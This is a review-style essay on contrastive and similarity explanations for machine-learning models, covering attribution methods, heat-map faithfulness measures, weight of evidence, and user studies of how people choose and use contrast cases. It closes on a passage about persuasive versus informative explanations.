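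The exact version requires changing and retraining the model, which slightly reduced its accuracy, though Opitz and colleagues describe a later approximation that works on unmodified models. A bigger problem is the length of the explanations. The strongest 5% of word pairs accounted for 77% of the similarity score on average, but the standard deviation was 133 percentage points. Möller and colleagues needed at least 78% of the pairs to bring the standard deviation below 5 points. For two ten-word sentences, a reader would have to look at no fewer than 78 of the 100 pairs.

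Images make the tables much larger. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) applies the same approach to models that score how well a caption fits a picture. In *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025), Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues hide random parts of the picture and caption, then fit a score to each part and each pair of parts. A picture with 196 patches and a caption with 30 word pieces form 25,425 pairs, so the researchers suggest keeping only the 72 most important parts, which leaves 2,556 pairs. Their explanations beat ordinary heat maps on two standard image collections, but a reader would still need a summary to use the explanations.

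### Similarity in named respects

Another approach is to build embeddings from parts that people can interpret. Opitz and colleagues describe S3BERT, a model that divides its embedding into sections for aspects such as the concepts in a sentence, its quantities and its negations. It gives "Two men are singing" and "Three men are singing" a similarity of 0.76, with the shared concepts raising the score and the different quantities lowering it. *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity* (2026) describes a method that compares only the passages in each document about an aspect the user names. This deals with Murphy and Medin's objection that two things have no single degree of similarity, because the user has to choose the respect in which to compare them.

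*Interpretable Text Embeddings Based on Hierarchical Questions* (Oda, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) builds embeddings from the answers to thousands of yes/no questions, such as whether a text is about health. To shorten the explanation, the method replaces specific questions with more general ones that cover them. The paper measures "cognitive load" by counting the questions answered yes for both texts, but doesn't test whether readers find the result easier to understand. The count also leaves out questions on which the texts differ. In Tversky's model, this means the explanation covers the common features and omits the distinctive ones, so it is more useful for explaining why two texts match than why they don't.

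In *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, Shin and Kim (2026) instead train a second network to rewrite an existing embedding's 1,024 numbers as 12,288 features, only 32 of which can be active for any sentence. A language model then labels each feature from the sentences that activate it most. Switching off a feature labelled "Industrial Safety" in a query about updated safety guidelines moved the top search result down to ninth place and moved sentences about changes in regulations up. This directly tests what the feature does, though only for one query. A label can also cover unrelated meanings. The feature for "Ajax" responds to a football club, a ship and a Greek hero, so two texts could share it and have nothing else in common.

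### Finding the phrases that differ

In *Explainable Semantic Textual Similarity via Dissimilar Span Detection*, Lozano, Dementieva and Fraser (2026) test whether explanations can find the phrases that make two sentences differ in meaning. They used a language model to rewrite phrases in existing sentences, then labelled by hand whether each change altered the meaning. For example, they counted "restored" and "destroyed" as different, but not "1980s" and "eighties". The dataset has 1,000 sentence pairs, 57% of which contain a difference in meaning.

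Besides LIME and SHAP, they tried a method that copies phrases from one sentence into every position in the other and records how much the similarity rises. This is close to using the second case as the baseline, and because the method tries every position, it doesn't need to know which words correspond. The table gives F1 scores, where 1 means the marked words match the human labels perfectly.

| Method | Pairs with a difference | Pairs without one | All pairs |
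|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.223 | 0.782 | 0.463 |
| SHAP | 0.131 | 0.434 | 0.366 |
| Copying phrases, small embedding model | 0.423 | 0.529 | 0.469 |
| Copying phrases, large embedding model | 0.459 | 0.666 | 0.547 |
| RoBERTa, trained on the task | 0.574 | 0.838 | 0.690 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.640 | 0.895 | 0.750 |
| Mark every word missing from the other sentence | 0.542 | 0.003 | 0.311 |
| Mark nothing | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.429 |

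SHAP's figures are inconsistent, since its overall score implies about 0.32 on pairs with a difference. Even 0.32 would be lower than the score for copying phrases. On these pairs, marking every new word beat all the methods based on embeddings, though it failed almost completely when the new words meant the same as the old ones.

Six annotators labelled 100 of the pairs and agreed well, with an average kappa of 0.87 on whether a phrase differed in meaning and 0.74 on where it began and ended. Agreement was far lower in the study by Li and colleagues, where people judged randomly paired items. The two studies gave different instructions, but they also used different materials. In this task, each rewritten phrase had an obvious counterpart in the other sentence.

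A high score in the table doesn't mean that a method explains a similarity model well. Claude and RoBERTa read the sentences without using the embedding model's score, so they can find a difference that had no effect on that score. Opitz and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that similarity models take too little account of negation. If a model ignores the word "not", a faithful explanation of its score should leave that word unmarked, which would lower the explanation's result in this test.

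## One photograph and two possible labels

An image classifier scores a photograph for every label in its list and returns the label with the highest score. If it returns "husky", a user might ask "why husky?" or "why husky and not Shih-tzu?". A standard heat map addresses only the first question, even if the user asked the second.

In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) distinguish explaining why one case got one label rather than another from explaining why two cases got different results, as with the loan applicants. Having only one case makes the arithmetic easier, but someone has to decide which of the classifier's outputs to explain.

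### Evidence that supports both labels

Suppose every label starts at 0 and two features of the photograph change the scores for the two breeds.

| Feature | Husky | Shih-tzu | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | +3 | +3 | 0 |
| Blue eyes | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Total | 4 | 2 | 2 |

An ordinary attribution for "husky" contains only the husky column, so fur ranks first. Fur is a correct answer to "why husky?", because the husky score would be only 1 without it. But fur raised the Shih-tzu score by as much, so citing it has the same weakness as citing Smith's syphilis when Jones had syphilis too. A contrastive attribution explains the difference between the two scores, so it gives fur 0 and blue eyes 2.

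Subtracting one column of the table from the other gives exactly the Shapley values of the score difference, even in a model with many interactions. This works because Shapley values are linear and both columns describe the same photograph, measured from the same baseline. Subtraction was misleading for the loan applicants because their two sets of Shapley values described different inputs.

A contrastive heat map of this photograph would highlight the eyes. The reader would still have to work out whether the eyes' colour, shape or position mattered, and what a Shih-tzu's eyes would have looked like. Eye colour is an alignable difference, but the map shows only the husky's eyes.

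### Raw scores or probabilities

The scores in the table are raw scores, also known as logits. The classifier turns them into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

p(husky) = exp(s_husky) / Σ exp(s_k)

Here s_k is the raw score of label k, and the sum covers every label. Adding the same amount to all the raw scores leaves the probabilities unchanged. So if husky and Shih-tzu were the only labels, fur would have no effect on the probability of "husky", and an attribution of that probability would assign the whole rise from 50% to 88% to blue eyes. The attribution would be contrastive even though no one had named a contrast case.

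Most classifiers have more than two labels, though. Suppose there is also a label "sled", whose raw score stays at 0 whatever the features.

| Features present | Probability of "husky" |
|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 33% |
| Fur only | 49% |
| Blue eyes only | 67% |
| Both | 87% |

The Shapley values are now 18 percentage points for fur and 36 for blue eyes. Fur counts again because it helps rule out the sled. So fur ranks first if we explain the husky's raw score, second if we explain its probability, and has a value of zero if we explain the difference between the two breeds' raw scores.

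*ECSEL* (2026), which presents a classifier built from readable equations, derives the general rule that a feature raises a label's probability only if its effect on that label's raw score exceeds its average effect on all the labels' scores, weighted by the labels' probabilities. Explaining the probability of "husky" therefore mainly involves comparing it with the most probable other labels. If the most probable of these were a wolf with equally blue eyes, the eyes would get little credit, even though they are all that separates the husky from the Shih-tzu. A user who wants a comparison with a particular label still needs to specify it.

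Wang and Wang proposed explaining probabilities for this reason in 2022, and Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated their experiments. Their formula subtracts the other labels' attributions from the chosen label's:

φ(husky) − Σ α_k φ(k)

The sum covers every label except husky, and α_k is label k's share of the probability not assigned to husky. For most methods based on gradients (how fast the output changes as each pixel changes), this gives the same map as explaining the probability directly, apart from overall scale.

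Eriksson and colleagues tested the idea on a network that identifies bird species, using photographs where the runner-up had a probability above 10%. Ordinary heat maps for the top two species looked much the same, but the contrastive maps were almost complementary. The researchers then blurred each photograph except where a map showed support for the runner-up. With Grad-CAM, a common method, the runner-up's average share of the top two labels' combined probability rose from 29% to 46% when they used ordinary maps and to 76% when they used contrastive ones. Subtracting a plain average of all the other labels barely changed the ordinary maps, so how the other labels are weighted matters.

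Two papers support using probabilities. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) points out that a change in one raw score may be mostly a shift shared by all the outputs, which softmax cancels, and that the raw score can move in the opposite direction to the probability. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that switching its image attributions from probabilities to raw scores lowered their quality score in all nine combinations of dataset and classifier, but did not change the ranking of methods.

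### Sorting heat maps by question

*Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) classifies heat maps along two axes, reference frame and granularity. The reference frame separates maps for a single label ("why husky?") from contrastive ones ("why husky and not Shih-tzu?"). Granularity separates maps for a specific label from maps for a group ("why dog?"). The axes can also be mixed, as in "why husky and not other dogs?"

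The same highlighted region can be a good answer to one question but not to another. Fur texture, for example, might help distinguish a husky from a Shih-tzu but be irrelevant to why the photograph shows a dog rather than a cat. Without a stated question, the reader has to guess which comparison the map is about.

Elisha and colleagues also propose four measures of faithfulness. For each, a program blacks out the most highlighted 10% of the pixels, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and summarises how the probabilities respond. A faithful map should have the following effects:

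- **Label against label:** blacking out the pixels that favour "convertible" over "sports car" should leave "sports car" well ahead.
- **Label against its group:** blacking out the pixels that favour "sports car" over other cars should make "sports car" less likely and the other cars more likely.
- **Group alone:** blacking out the pixels that support "car" should lower the average probability of the labels in that group.
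- **Group against group:** blacking out the pixels that favour cars over trucks should make cars less likely and trucks more likely.

They scored five methods for each of two kinds of neural network, with one method, IIA, on both lists. They adapted the methods to each question, for example by explaining the difference between two labels' scores. These are the results for one network of each kind on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Higher scores are better.

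| Method | Label against label | Label against its group | Group alone | Group against group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Convolutional network (ResNet-50)* | | | | |
| IIA | 25.1 | 5.4 | 46.2 | 36.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 22.6 | 4.5 | 42.6 | 32.5 |
| Score-CAM | 22.1 | 4.4 | 41.7 | 31.6 |
| SHAP | 15.9 | 3.3 | 33.2 | 26.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 13.5 | 2.7 | 27.6 | 23.5 |
| *Transformer (ViT-B)* | | | | |
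| IIA | 20.1 | 4.5 | 39.2 | 29.7 |
| Transformer Attribution | 18.5 | 4.1 | 37.2 | 27.1 |
| Generic Attention Explainability | 18.2 | 4.0 | 36.6 | 26.7 |
| Attention Rollout | 14.7 | 3.2 | 30.2 | 22.5 |
| Grad-CAM for transformers | 12.5 | 2.7 | 26.8 | 20.6 |

IIA came first on all but one measure, and the results on two other image collections were similar. Three of the paper's four authors helped develop IIA in 2023. The exception was CDROP, an older contrastive measure on which IIA came third. Elisha and colleagues take this as a sign that CDROP is flawed. They may be right, since they also give technical reasons for distrusting it, but someone who trusted CDROP could as easily take the result as evidence against IIA.

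They also infer from the higher scores in the last two columns that groups are easier to explain than individual labels. This is doubtful because the columns don't seem to share a scale. The probabilities of all the labels add up to 100%, and each group has at least five labels, so the average drop across a group can't exceed 20 percentage points. Yet scores for "group alone" reach 46, so they can't be average drops in percentage points. It is safer to compare methods within a column than to compare scores across columns.

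Elisha and colleagues describe their framework as aligned with human understanding, but they didn't test it on people. They automatically chose the highest-scoring alternative in the same group as the contrast case, which may not be the one a user has in mind. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of 68 user studies of heat maps, warns that automatic measures typically give different results from studies in which people work with the maps. So a high score on these measures shows that a map highlights pixels that matter to the model's choice between two labels, but a person may or may not learn anything from seeing them.

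### Weight of evidence

A different approach begins with the alternatives. The weight of evidence is an old statistical measure of how strongly an observation e favours one hypothesis h over a rival h′:

woe(h/h′ : e) = log [P(e | h) / P(e | h′)]

The ratio compares how likely the observation would be under each hypothesis. If fur is equally likely in photographs of huskies and Shih-tzus, the ratio is 1 and the weight is 0. If blue eyes are 7.4 times as likely in a photograph of a husky, the weight is 2. These weights match the numbers in the contrastive attribution above. Both use the same unit because the difference between two raw scores is the logarithm of the ratio of the two labels' probabilities.

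Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, turned this measure into a method for explaining classifiers. They show that it is equivalent to methods such as LIME and SHAP for some simple classifiers, including logistic regression, but not in general. One difference is that weight of evidence keeps the evidence separate from how common each label is:

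final log odds = prior log odds + weight of evidence

If Shih-tzus were three times as common as huskies in the data, the prior log odds of a husky would be −1.1. Adding the eyes' contribution of 2 gives 0.9, or odds of about 2.5 to 1 in favour of the husky. A user would see both that the eyes strongly favour a husky and that huskies are less common than Shih-tzus, whereas an attribution of the final probability combines the two.

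The method grew out of a criticism of ordinary attributions. In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Daumé and colleagues (2019) called attribution scores "absolute" because they explain only the predicted outcome and name no alternative. They also objected that such scores cover only what is present in the input and explain every feature at once. Calling attributions absolute is fair when they explain one raw score, but less fair when they explain a probability, which implicitly compares the label with every other label, though the user can't see which ones mattered.

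They want an explanation to rule out every alternative, which could take a very long time with a thousand labels, so they rule out groups of labels in stages. For a patient with flu, the first stage might explain why the model favoured viral diseases over bacterial ones, and the second why it favoured flu over other viral diseases. If the labels have no natural groups, a program can choose groups that roughly halve the number of labels left at each stage. A thousand labels would still take about ten stages, whereas Miller found that people tend to settle for one or two causes.

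When features tend to occur together, the weight of each also depends on which features the program has already counted, so a different order can give different weights. The method needs the probability of the features given the label, but most classifiers compute only the probability of the label given the features. For a black-box model, a program has to estimate the missing probabilities by fitting a second model to the classifier's predictions. This is hard for photographs, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues describe the method's use on images as limited. In the 2019 paper, they applied it to small images of handwritten digits, where it picked out squares that favoured a 9 or a 4 over a 3 or a 7.

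In the 2021 study, ten machine-learning practitioners used the method. After a tutorial of about 40 minutes, they thought aloud as they answered questions about a model that used 59 features to sort news articles into six categories. Seven struggled with prior probabilities during the tutorial. Seven accurately answered questions about why the model had ruled out certain categories, using the explanations in stages. Two gave wrong answers because they confused negative weights of evidence with negative feature values.

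These results suggest that specialists can use the explanations after some training, but they can't show that people without a technical background could follow them. They also can't show that weight of evidence works better than an ordinary attribution, because the study had no group using LIME or SHAP, and participants needed the staged explanations to answer the questions about ruled-out categories precisely.

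### Predicting a language model's next word

Contrasts should matter more when there are more possible outputs, and a language model chooses each word from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Yin and Neubig (2022) studied this with GPT-2, a 2019 model, in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*. When GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking", an ordinary attribution method traced the choice mostly to "from". That helps explain why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why the model chose "barking" over "crying" or "walking". When "barking" was compared with "crying", "dog" became important, and when it was compared with "walking", "stop" did.

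Yin and Neubig adapted three attribution methods to explain the difference between two words' scores. The simplest method erases one input word and measures how much more the predicted word's score drops than the alternative's.

They first checked the attributions on sentences where grammar determines which input word matters. In "Katherine can't help herself", "Katherine" makes "herself" correct and "himself" wrong. For sentences like this, one of the ordinary methods (gradient × input) ranked an average of 1.4 other words above the right one, while its contrastive version ranked 0.5. Contrastive attributions did better overall, but not always. In "Phillip was lifting this mouse", the word that rules out "mice" is "this", immediately before the answer. For sentences like this, the contrastive version did much worse, ranking an average of 2.04 words above the right one, compared with 0.03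 for the ordinary version. Ordinary attributions tend to favour the last word before the prediction, so they do well when that word is the right one.

In the user study, ten graduate students in machine learning made 4,000 judgements in total. Each time, they saw the start of a sentence and two possible next words, such as "son" and "brother", and chose the one they thought GPT-2 had rated more likely. They also saw an attribution, except in the condition with no explanation. GPT-2 was right about the next word in half of the examples.

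| Explanation | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Rated useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient × input, ordinary | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient × input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure, ordinary | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Naming the alternative added about 1.5 percentage points. Yin and Neubig call this a significant improvement, but the p-value was 0.050, at the usual threshold. When GPT-2 was wrong, people did little better than chance with any explanation. The paper's two analyses also differ on where the benefit came from. The statistical model shows a gain on sentences that GPT-2 got right (p = 0.005), but in the plain averages for those sentences, naming the alternative helped slightly with one method and hurt with the other.

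The students also saw an explanation of the choice they were trying to guess. The study therefore tests whether they could infer a choice from its explanation, which is easier than learning how the model works and predicting its next choice without an explanation. The best-supported result is that people rated the contrastive version of erasure useful far more often than the ordinary version.

### Whether people change their reasons

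The case for contrastive attributions rests partly on the claim, made in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021), that humans intuitively produce and interpret explanations contrastively. In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) tested this by asking people to mark the words that explained a person's job in 100 short biographies of psychologists, surgeons, nurses, dentists and physicians. Some annotators explained why a text described, for example, a surgeon, while others explained why it described a surgeon rather than a physician. Three people marked each biography in each condition.

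People marked eight words on average for the plain question and four for the contrastive one. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only for the plain question. Physicians have medical degrees too, so the degree doesn't distinguish a surgeon from a physician, just as having fur doesn't distinguish one breed from another.

Eberle and colleagues nevertheless conclude that people do not necessarily explain contrastively. Their main reason is that annotators who had answered different questions agreed about as well as those who had answered the same one. Agreement between the two conditions, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.4 to 0.73 depending on the job. But kappa can't be very high when one group marks twice as many words as the other. If one group marks eight words in a 60-word biography and the other marks four of those eight, kappa is only 0.63. The reported figures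 are therefore compatible with people starting from much the same list of words and removing those that fit both jobs.

The result is also at most weak evidence against Miller's view that people have an unstated contrast case in mind. Annotators who answered the plain question may have compared a surgeon with other medical jobs anyway, which would make their answers similar to the contrastive ones. An experimenter could test this by using a wider range of alternatives and checking whether people who explain "surgeon rather than accountant" include "medical degree" again.

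Eberle and colleagues also compared ordinary and contrastive attributions for nine language models. On the biographies, the two kinds correlated at 0.88 to 0.93 for the three RoBERTa models and 0.74 to 0.78 for the GPT-2 models, but only 0.38 to 0.62 for the T5 models. Both kinds agreed about equally well with the words people had marked. For film reviews, which had only two labels, positive and negative, the correlation was above 0.99, probably because evidence for one label was already evidence against the other.

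This study and Yin and Neubig's can both be right, because they measured different things. Naming an alternative may help a reader slightly, even if people explaining their own choices mark similar words whether or not an alternative is named. The tasks also differed, and choosing among five jobs leaves much less room for confusion than choosing from a full vocabulary. Eberle and colleagues suggest that contrasts are more useful for models that generate text, and that their results might change with hundreds of closely related labels.

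Both studies used models that are several generations old. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, finds that generated text adds a complication because the model's earlier output becomes part of its input. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", an attribution for "noir" may favour "Le chien est", because those words help predict what comes next. If only the English words can receive credit, it goes to "black" instead.

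Nguyen found that on 120 factual questions, when all the preceding words could receive credit, the model's own earlier words got 29% and the question got 25%. Someone investigating a false statement in a summary could wrongly conclude from a similar result that the source document had little to do with the error. Nguyen also wants researchers to state which score an attribution explains, because two attributions for the same word can explain different quantities, such as its raw score and its probability.

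## Explaining against the answer a person expected

Someone asked the bank robber Willie Sutton why he robbed banks, and he replied, "because that's where the money is". His answer explains why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed at all. *Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) uses the example to show that an answer can be true and still not address the question, because the person answering has assumed the wrong contrast case.

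In most of the studies of image labels and next words, the experimenter or a program chose the alternative. A user who asks "why husky?" may have a Shih-tzu in mind, or a wolf, and usually doesn't say which. To give a useful contrastive explanation, a system has to ask the user, infer the alternative from context, or predict what the user would have answered.

### Inferring the contrast case

Besch and Gerstenberg wrote five short scenarios with three versions of each. In one, Sally opens a window, and someone asks why. The researchers divided 200 people into four groups of about 50. The first group chose, from three options, which alternative the questioner had in mind. The other groups read the same scenarios but answered a different question:

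- what could happen next, before learning what Sally did
- which alternative was closest to what she did
- what could have happened instead

Answers to the last question best predicted which contrast case the first group chose. Across the 45 options, the correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.62 for closeness and 0.58 for what could happen next.

Besch and Gerstenberg's explanation is that the event changes what people expect. In one version of the scenario, Frank wants cooler air, and turning on the air conditioning would work better than opening the window. Before anything happens, a reader might expect Frank to act. Once Sally has opened the window, the obvious alternative is that she could have turned on the air conditioning.

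The result is less surprising than the correlation makes it seem, because "what could have happened instead?" is almost a direct request for the contrast case. Participants also had to assume that the questioner knew everything they knew. But someone questioning an AI model often knows much less about the case than the model's input contains, or knows something the input leaves out.

The researchers gave the same tasks to four language models and sampled 50 answers per question. Llama 3.1 70B's most common choice of contrast case matched people's in 12 of the 15 scenarios, and GPT-5.2's matched in 10. The choices of two much smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B, matched in 6 and 5, about as many as expected from random guessing.

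Besch and Gerstenberg also compared the full spread of answers using cross-entropy, where a lower score means a closer match to people. The four models scored from 1.65 to 2.63, while one half of the human participants scored 0.86 against the other half. This comparison makes the models look worse than they are, because cross-entropy heavily penalises a model for giving the same answer every time when people disagree. A program that chose at random would score about 1.1, better than all four models.

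The models differed more clearly from people in that their choices were less closely related to their own stated expectations. Judgements of what could have happened instead explained 67% of the variation in people's choices, but only 37% for GPT-5.2, 31% for Llama and less for the other two. All four are now older models, and they had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first. Besch and Gerstenberg suggest that people using chatbots may need to state the contrast they have in mind.

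### Predicting what a person would choose

Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, avoid interpreting the question by predicting which answer the person would have given unaided. They tested this on choosing the best of seven exercises for a fictional character. Natalie, for example, is 62, does little exercise, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and enjoys indoor and group activities. The method has four steps:

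1. A task model chooses an exercise. For Natalie, it chooses pilates.
2. A second model, trained on choices by people with no AI assistance, predicts a likely human choice. Here, it predicts resistance training.
3. A program compares the two exercises on each criterion, using the task model's weights.
4. A language model (GPT-4) turns the differences into sentences and adds background facts, such as that pilates lengthens muscles.

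The researchers fitted the task model to 322 comparisons between exercises by a kinesiology expert, and the human model to 100 choices by 20 people recruited online. Both models are additive, with weights for intensity, goals and preferences, so the third step can subtract one exercise's contributions from the other's. These invented scores show this subtraction, with swimming added as another choice someone might have expected.

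| Criterion | Pilates | Resistance training | Swimming | Pilates minus resistance training | Pilates minus swimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muscle building | 2 | 3 | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Flexibility | 3 | 0 | 1 | +3 | +2 |
| Group setting | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 2 | +2 | +4 |

The explanation for Natalie starts with the concession that resistance training may build more muscle, followed by the point that pilates does more for flexibility. It leaves out the group setting, on which the two are equal. An ordinary explanation would list everything in favour of pilates, including its low intensity and its indoor, group setting.

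The method predicts a person's choice but doesn't identify the reasoning behind it. One person might choose resistance training because they overlooked Natalie's wish for flexibility, and another because they think it improves flexibility, but both would get the same explanation. The researchers had a separate set of weights for how people judge exercises, but they used it only to predict the choice.

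### Later decisions improved, but assisted ones did not

In the experiment, 628 people first chose exercises for five characters without help. They then did 14 cases in one of five conditions, then another five without help. The AI suggested the right exercise in 10 of the 14 cases. The table shows how often people followed its wrong suggestions and how often they were right in the final five cases, adjusted for their performance in the first five.

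| Condition | Followed wrong suggestions | Correct afterwards, unaided |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Contrast with the predicted choice | 58% | 47% |
| Contrast with a random exercise | 54% | 41% |
| Contrast with the person's own stated choice | 59% | 43% |

People who had seen contrasts with the predicted choice did significantly better afterwards than those who had seen ordinary explanations (p = 0.02). The difference was 8 percentage points, or 0.4 of a question out of five. The result is still encouraging because these people were working alone and could not copy the AI. The test was close to a forward simulation, since the expert's model both defined the right answers and produced the AI's correct suggestions.

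The predicted contrast did not improve human-AI team accuracy. In the 14 assisted cases, people were right 56% of the time with it and 58% with ordinary explanations. When the AI was wrong, people with AI support chose the right exercise 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working alone on the same questions.

The design made these errors hard to catch. For each wrong suggestion, the researchers chose the wrong exercise that the human model rated highest and contrasted it with the next highest. Participants therefore saw reasons to prefer the more tempting of two wrong answers. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that contrasting the suggestion with a better alternative might have reduced people's reliance on the AI, which would be worth testing.

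The benefit also varied between people. After seeing predicted contrasts, people who scored high on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking were right 52% of the time, compared with 42% for those who scored low. The researchers tested people immediately after the assisted cases, so it is unknown how long the learning lasts.

### When the prediction is wrong

Suppose someone had expected swimming for Natalie. The explanation above gives reasons why pilates beats resistance training but omits the group setting, which is one of the reasons pilates beats swimming. The person would have to work out the comparison with swimming themselves.

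The condition with random exercises shows roughly how much harm bad predictions do. People did slightly worse afterwards than with predicted contrasts (41% against 47%), but the difference was not significant (p = 0.09), and they did no worse than people who had seen ordinary explanations. This may be a lenient test, because most of the seven exercises suit some of a character's needs, whereas a random medical treatment would often be absurd.

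A bigger problem for the theory is that contrasting the AI's answer with a person's actual choice did not help more than contrasting it with a predicted choice. In the last condition, people stated their choice first, so the explanation could address that exact alternative. They were right 43% of the time afterwards, which was not significantly different from people who saw a predicted contrast or an ordinary explanation. This may be because people whose choice matched the AI's got an ordinary explanation, so the group saw fewer contrasts overall. People in this condition also felt less competent and less free in their choices than people who saw a predicted contrast, perhaps because the AI kept correcting them.

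Asking people for their own answer first at least reveals when the AI's suggestion is unexpected. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a study in which people recorded a quick choice before seeing the AI's suggestion. How much attention they paid to the explanation depended on how surprising they found it.

The human model predicted individuals' choices only moderately well. Given two exercises, it identified the one a person would prefer 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Averaging also removed many of people's mistakes from its predictions. The model chose the correct exercise for 60% of new characters, while the people it learned from were right only 30% of the time. When the model's first choice was correct, the method used the model's second choice as the contrast case and still told participants that many people would choose that exercise.

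A wrong prediction can also influence the reader. People who rejected the AI's suggestion were more likely to pick the displayed alternative than people who had not seen it. The rates were similar whether the alternative was predicted or random. The statement that "many people would choose resistance training" may therefore create the expectation it is supposed to describe.

Buçinca and colleagues didn't test the simpler option of using the task model's own second choice as the contrast case. In their simulations, that choice matched the human model's alternative 63% of the time. Because they didn't test it, it's unclear from the experiment how much of the benefit came from predicting people and how much from comparing two plausible exercises.

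### Shorter explanations of a robot's actions

*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* distinguishes three easily confused properties of an explanation: its length, whether people prefer it and whether it works. Winikoff (2026) studies software agents that choose actions using explicit beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). An agent's options form a tree of goals and actions, so a program can read the reasons for an action directly from the tree.

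In one example, an agent picks up its own staff card on the way to getting coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six parts: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, had its own card, had available the staff card that the kitchen requires, couldn't get coffee from Ann's office because she was out, preferred its own card to a colleague's, and preferred kitchen coffee to coffee from the shop. If the question is why it took its own card rather than a colleague's, the program drops any reason that applies equally to both actions, leaving only that the agent had its own card and preferred using it.

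If the user names no alternative, the program checks every other action the agent could have taken and keeps a reason if it is relevant to any of them. This avoids wrongly guessing which alternative the user had in mind, but makes the explanation longer. Winikoff measured how much naming an alternative shortens explanations on 1,000 randomly generated trees. Once full explanations had more than 10 parts, the typical contrastive explanation stayed about the same length however long the full one became.

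People preferred the shorter, contrastive explanations only for some actions. Winikoff analysed responses from 104 people, who saw a full explanation, a contrastive one or none for each of six actions by a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. At the end, everyone compared both kinds of explanation. They preferred the contrastive one for two actions and the full one for two others, with no significant preference for the remaining two. Ratings of quality and level of detail did not differ significantly between the two kinds.

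People preferred full explanations for two actions, possibly because the contrastive explanations addressed alternatives they hadn't expected. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation was "I did this because I have a spatula". Winikoff suspects that people hadn't thought of the unstated alternative, tossing the pancake, and wanted the omitted reason, that the first side was ready. In the other, a drone had agreed to guide a rescuer but flew towards a charging station. The contrastive explanation was that it hadn't started charging because it wasn't at the station yet. Most people would probably have wondered why it wasn't guiding the rescuer, and only the full explanation included the low battery.

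People trusted the robot more with contrastive explanations than with full ones (median 3.5 versus 3.0 on a five-point scale), and the gap for the drone was similar. Trust among people who saw no explanation fell in between, so neither kind was clearly better than giving no explanation. For the spatula and charging-station actions, people who saw no explanation were more confident than those who saw full explanations that the system had acted correctly.

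Winikoff counts higher trust as effectiveness because both systems were behaving properly. But participants never had to predict an action or spot a mistake, and they rated their own understanding, so the study can't show whether contrastive explanations would help people notice when a robot is wrong. These explanations might raise trust in a faulty robot just as much.

### Different comparisons for different people

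Even after a system identifies which outcome surprised someone, it still has to choose what to compare their case with. A rejected loan applicant could be compared with a successful applicant, with their own situation last year, or with a hypothetical version of themselves who earns more. *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues, 2025) tested these three comparisons, two kinds of comparison with people who got the same result, and a complete explanation with no comparison. Each of 698 people read about one of six decisions and ranked all six explanations.

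Complete explanations came first overall, including for trust and understandability, but the ranking depended on the decision:

- For a refused loan, people favoured the hypothetical change and the comparison with a successful applicant.
- For a predicted late arrival, a comparison with the driver's usual journey did about as well as the complete explanation.
- For a high risk of heart trouble, a comparison with someone at lower risk did about as well as the complete explanation.

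People facing the same kind of decision also disagreed about comparisons. In written comments, 13 people rejected comparisons altogether, and 14 didn't want the system to compare them with others. Another 17 liked comparisons with typical people or people similar to themselves. These numbers are small, but they make it unlikely that one kind of comparison will suit everybody.

The study measured preferences between explanations of imaginary decisions, so it doesn't show which explanation people would understand best. The three comparisons with a different outcome were also much shorter than the complete explanation. People may have ranked them low because they wanted more information, rather than because they objected to the comparison itself. Participants said the complete explanation made it harder to pick out the important information, yet they rated it best for understanding the decision.

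### Persuading without informing

Some of Ahn and colleagues' participants chose explanations that mentioned what they already thought was important. One supported an explanation of the loan decision by saying "income matters". A system that can predict what people believe can explain where the model differs from them, but it can also pick reasons they will readily accept. A persuasive explanation makes people agree with the model whether it is right or wrong, while an informative one should help them tell which it is, or make better decisions later on their own.

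In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Li and Yin (2024) started by modelling people, as Buçinca and colleagues did. They showed 272 people AI recommendations with feature attributions, then trained a network to predict each person's decision from the case, the recommendation and the attribution. Its accuracy ranged from 65% to 79% across four tasks, such as guessing whether someone earned more than $50,000.

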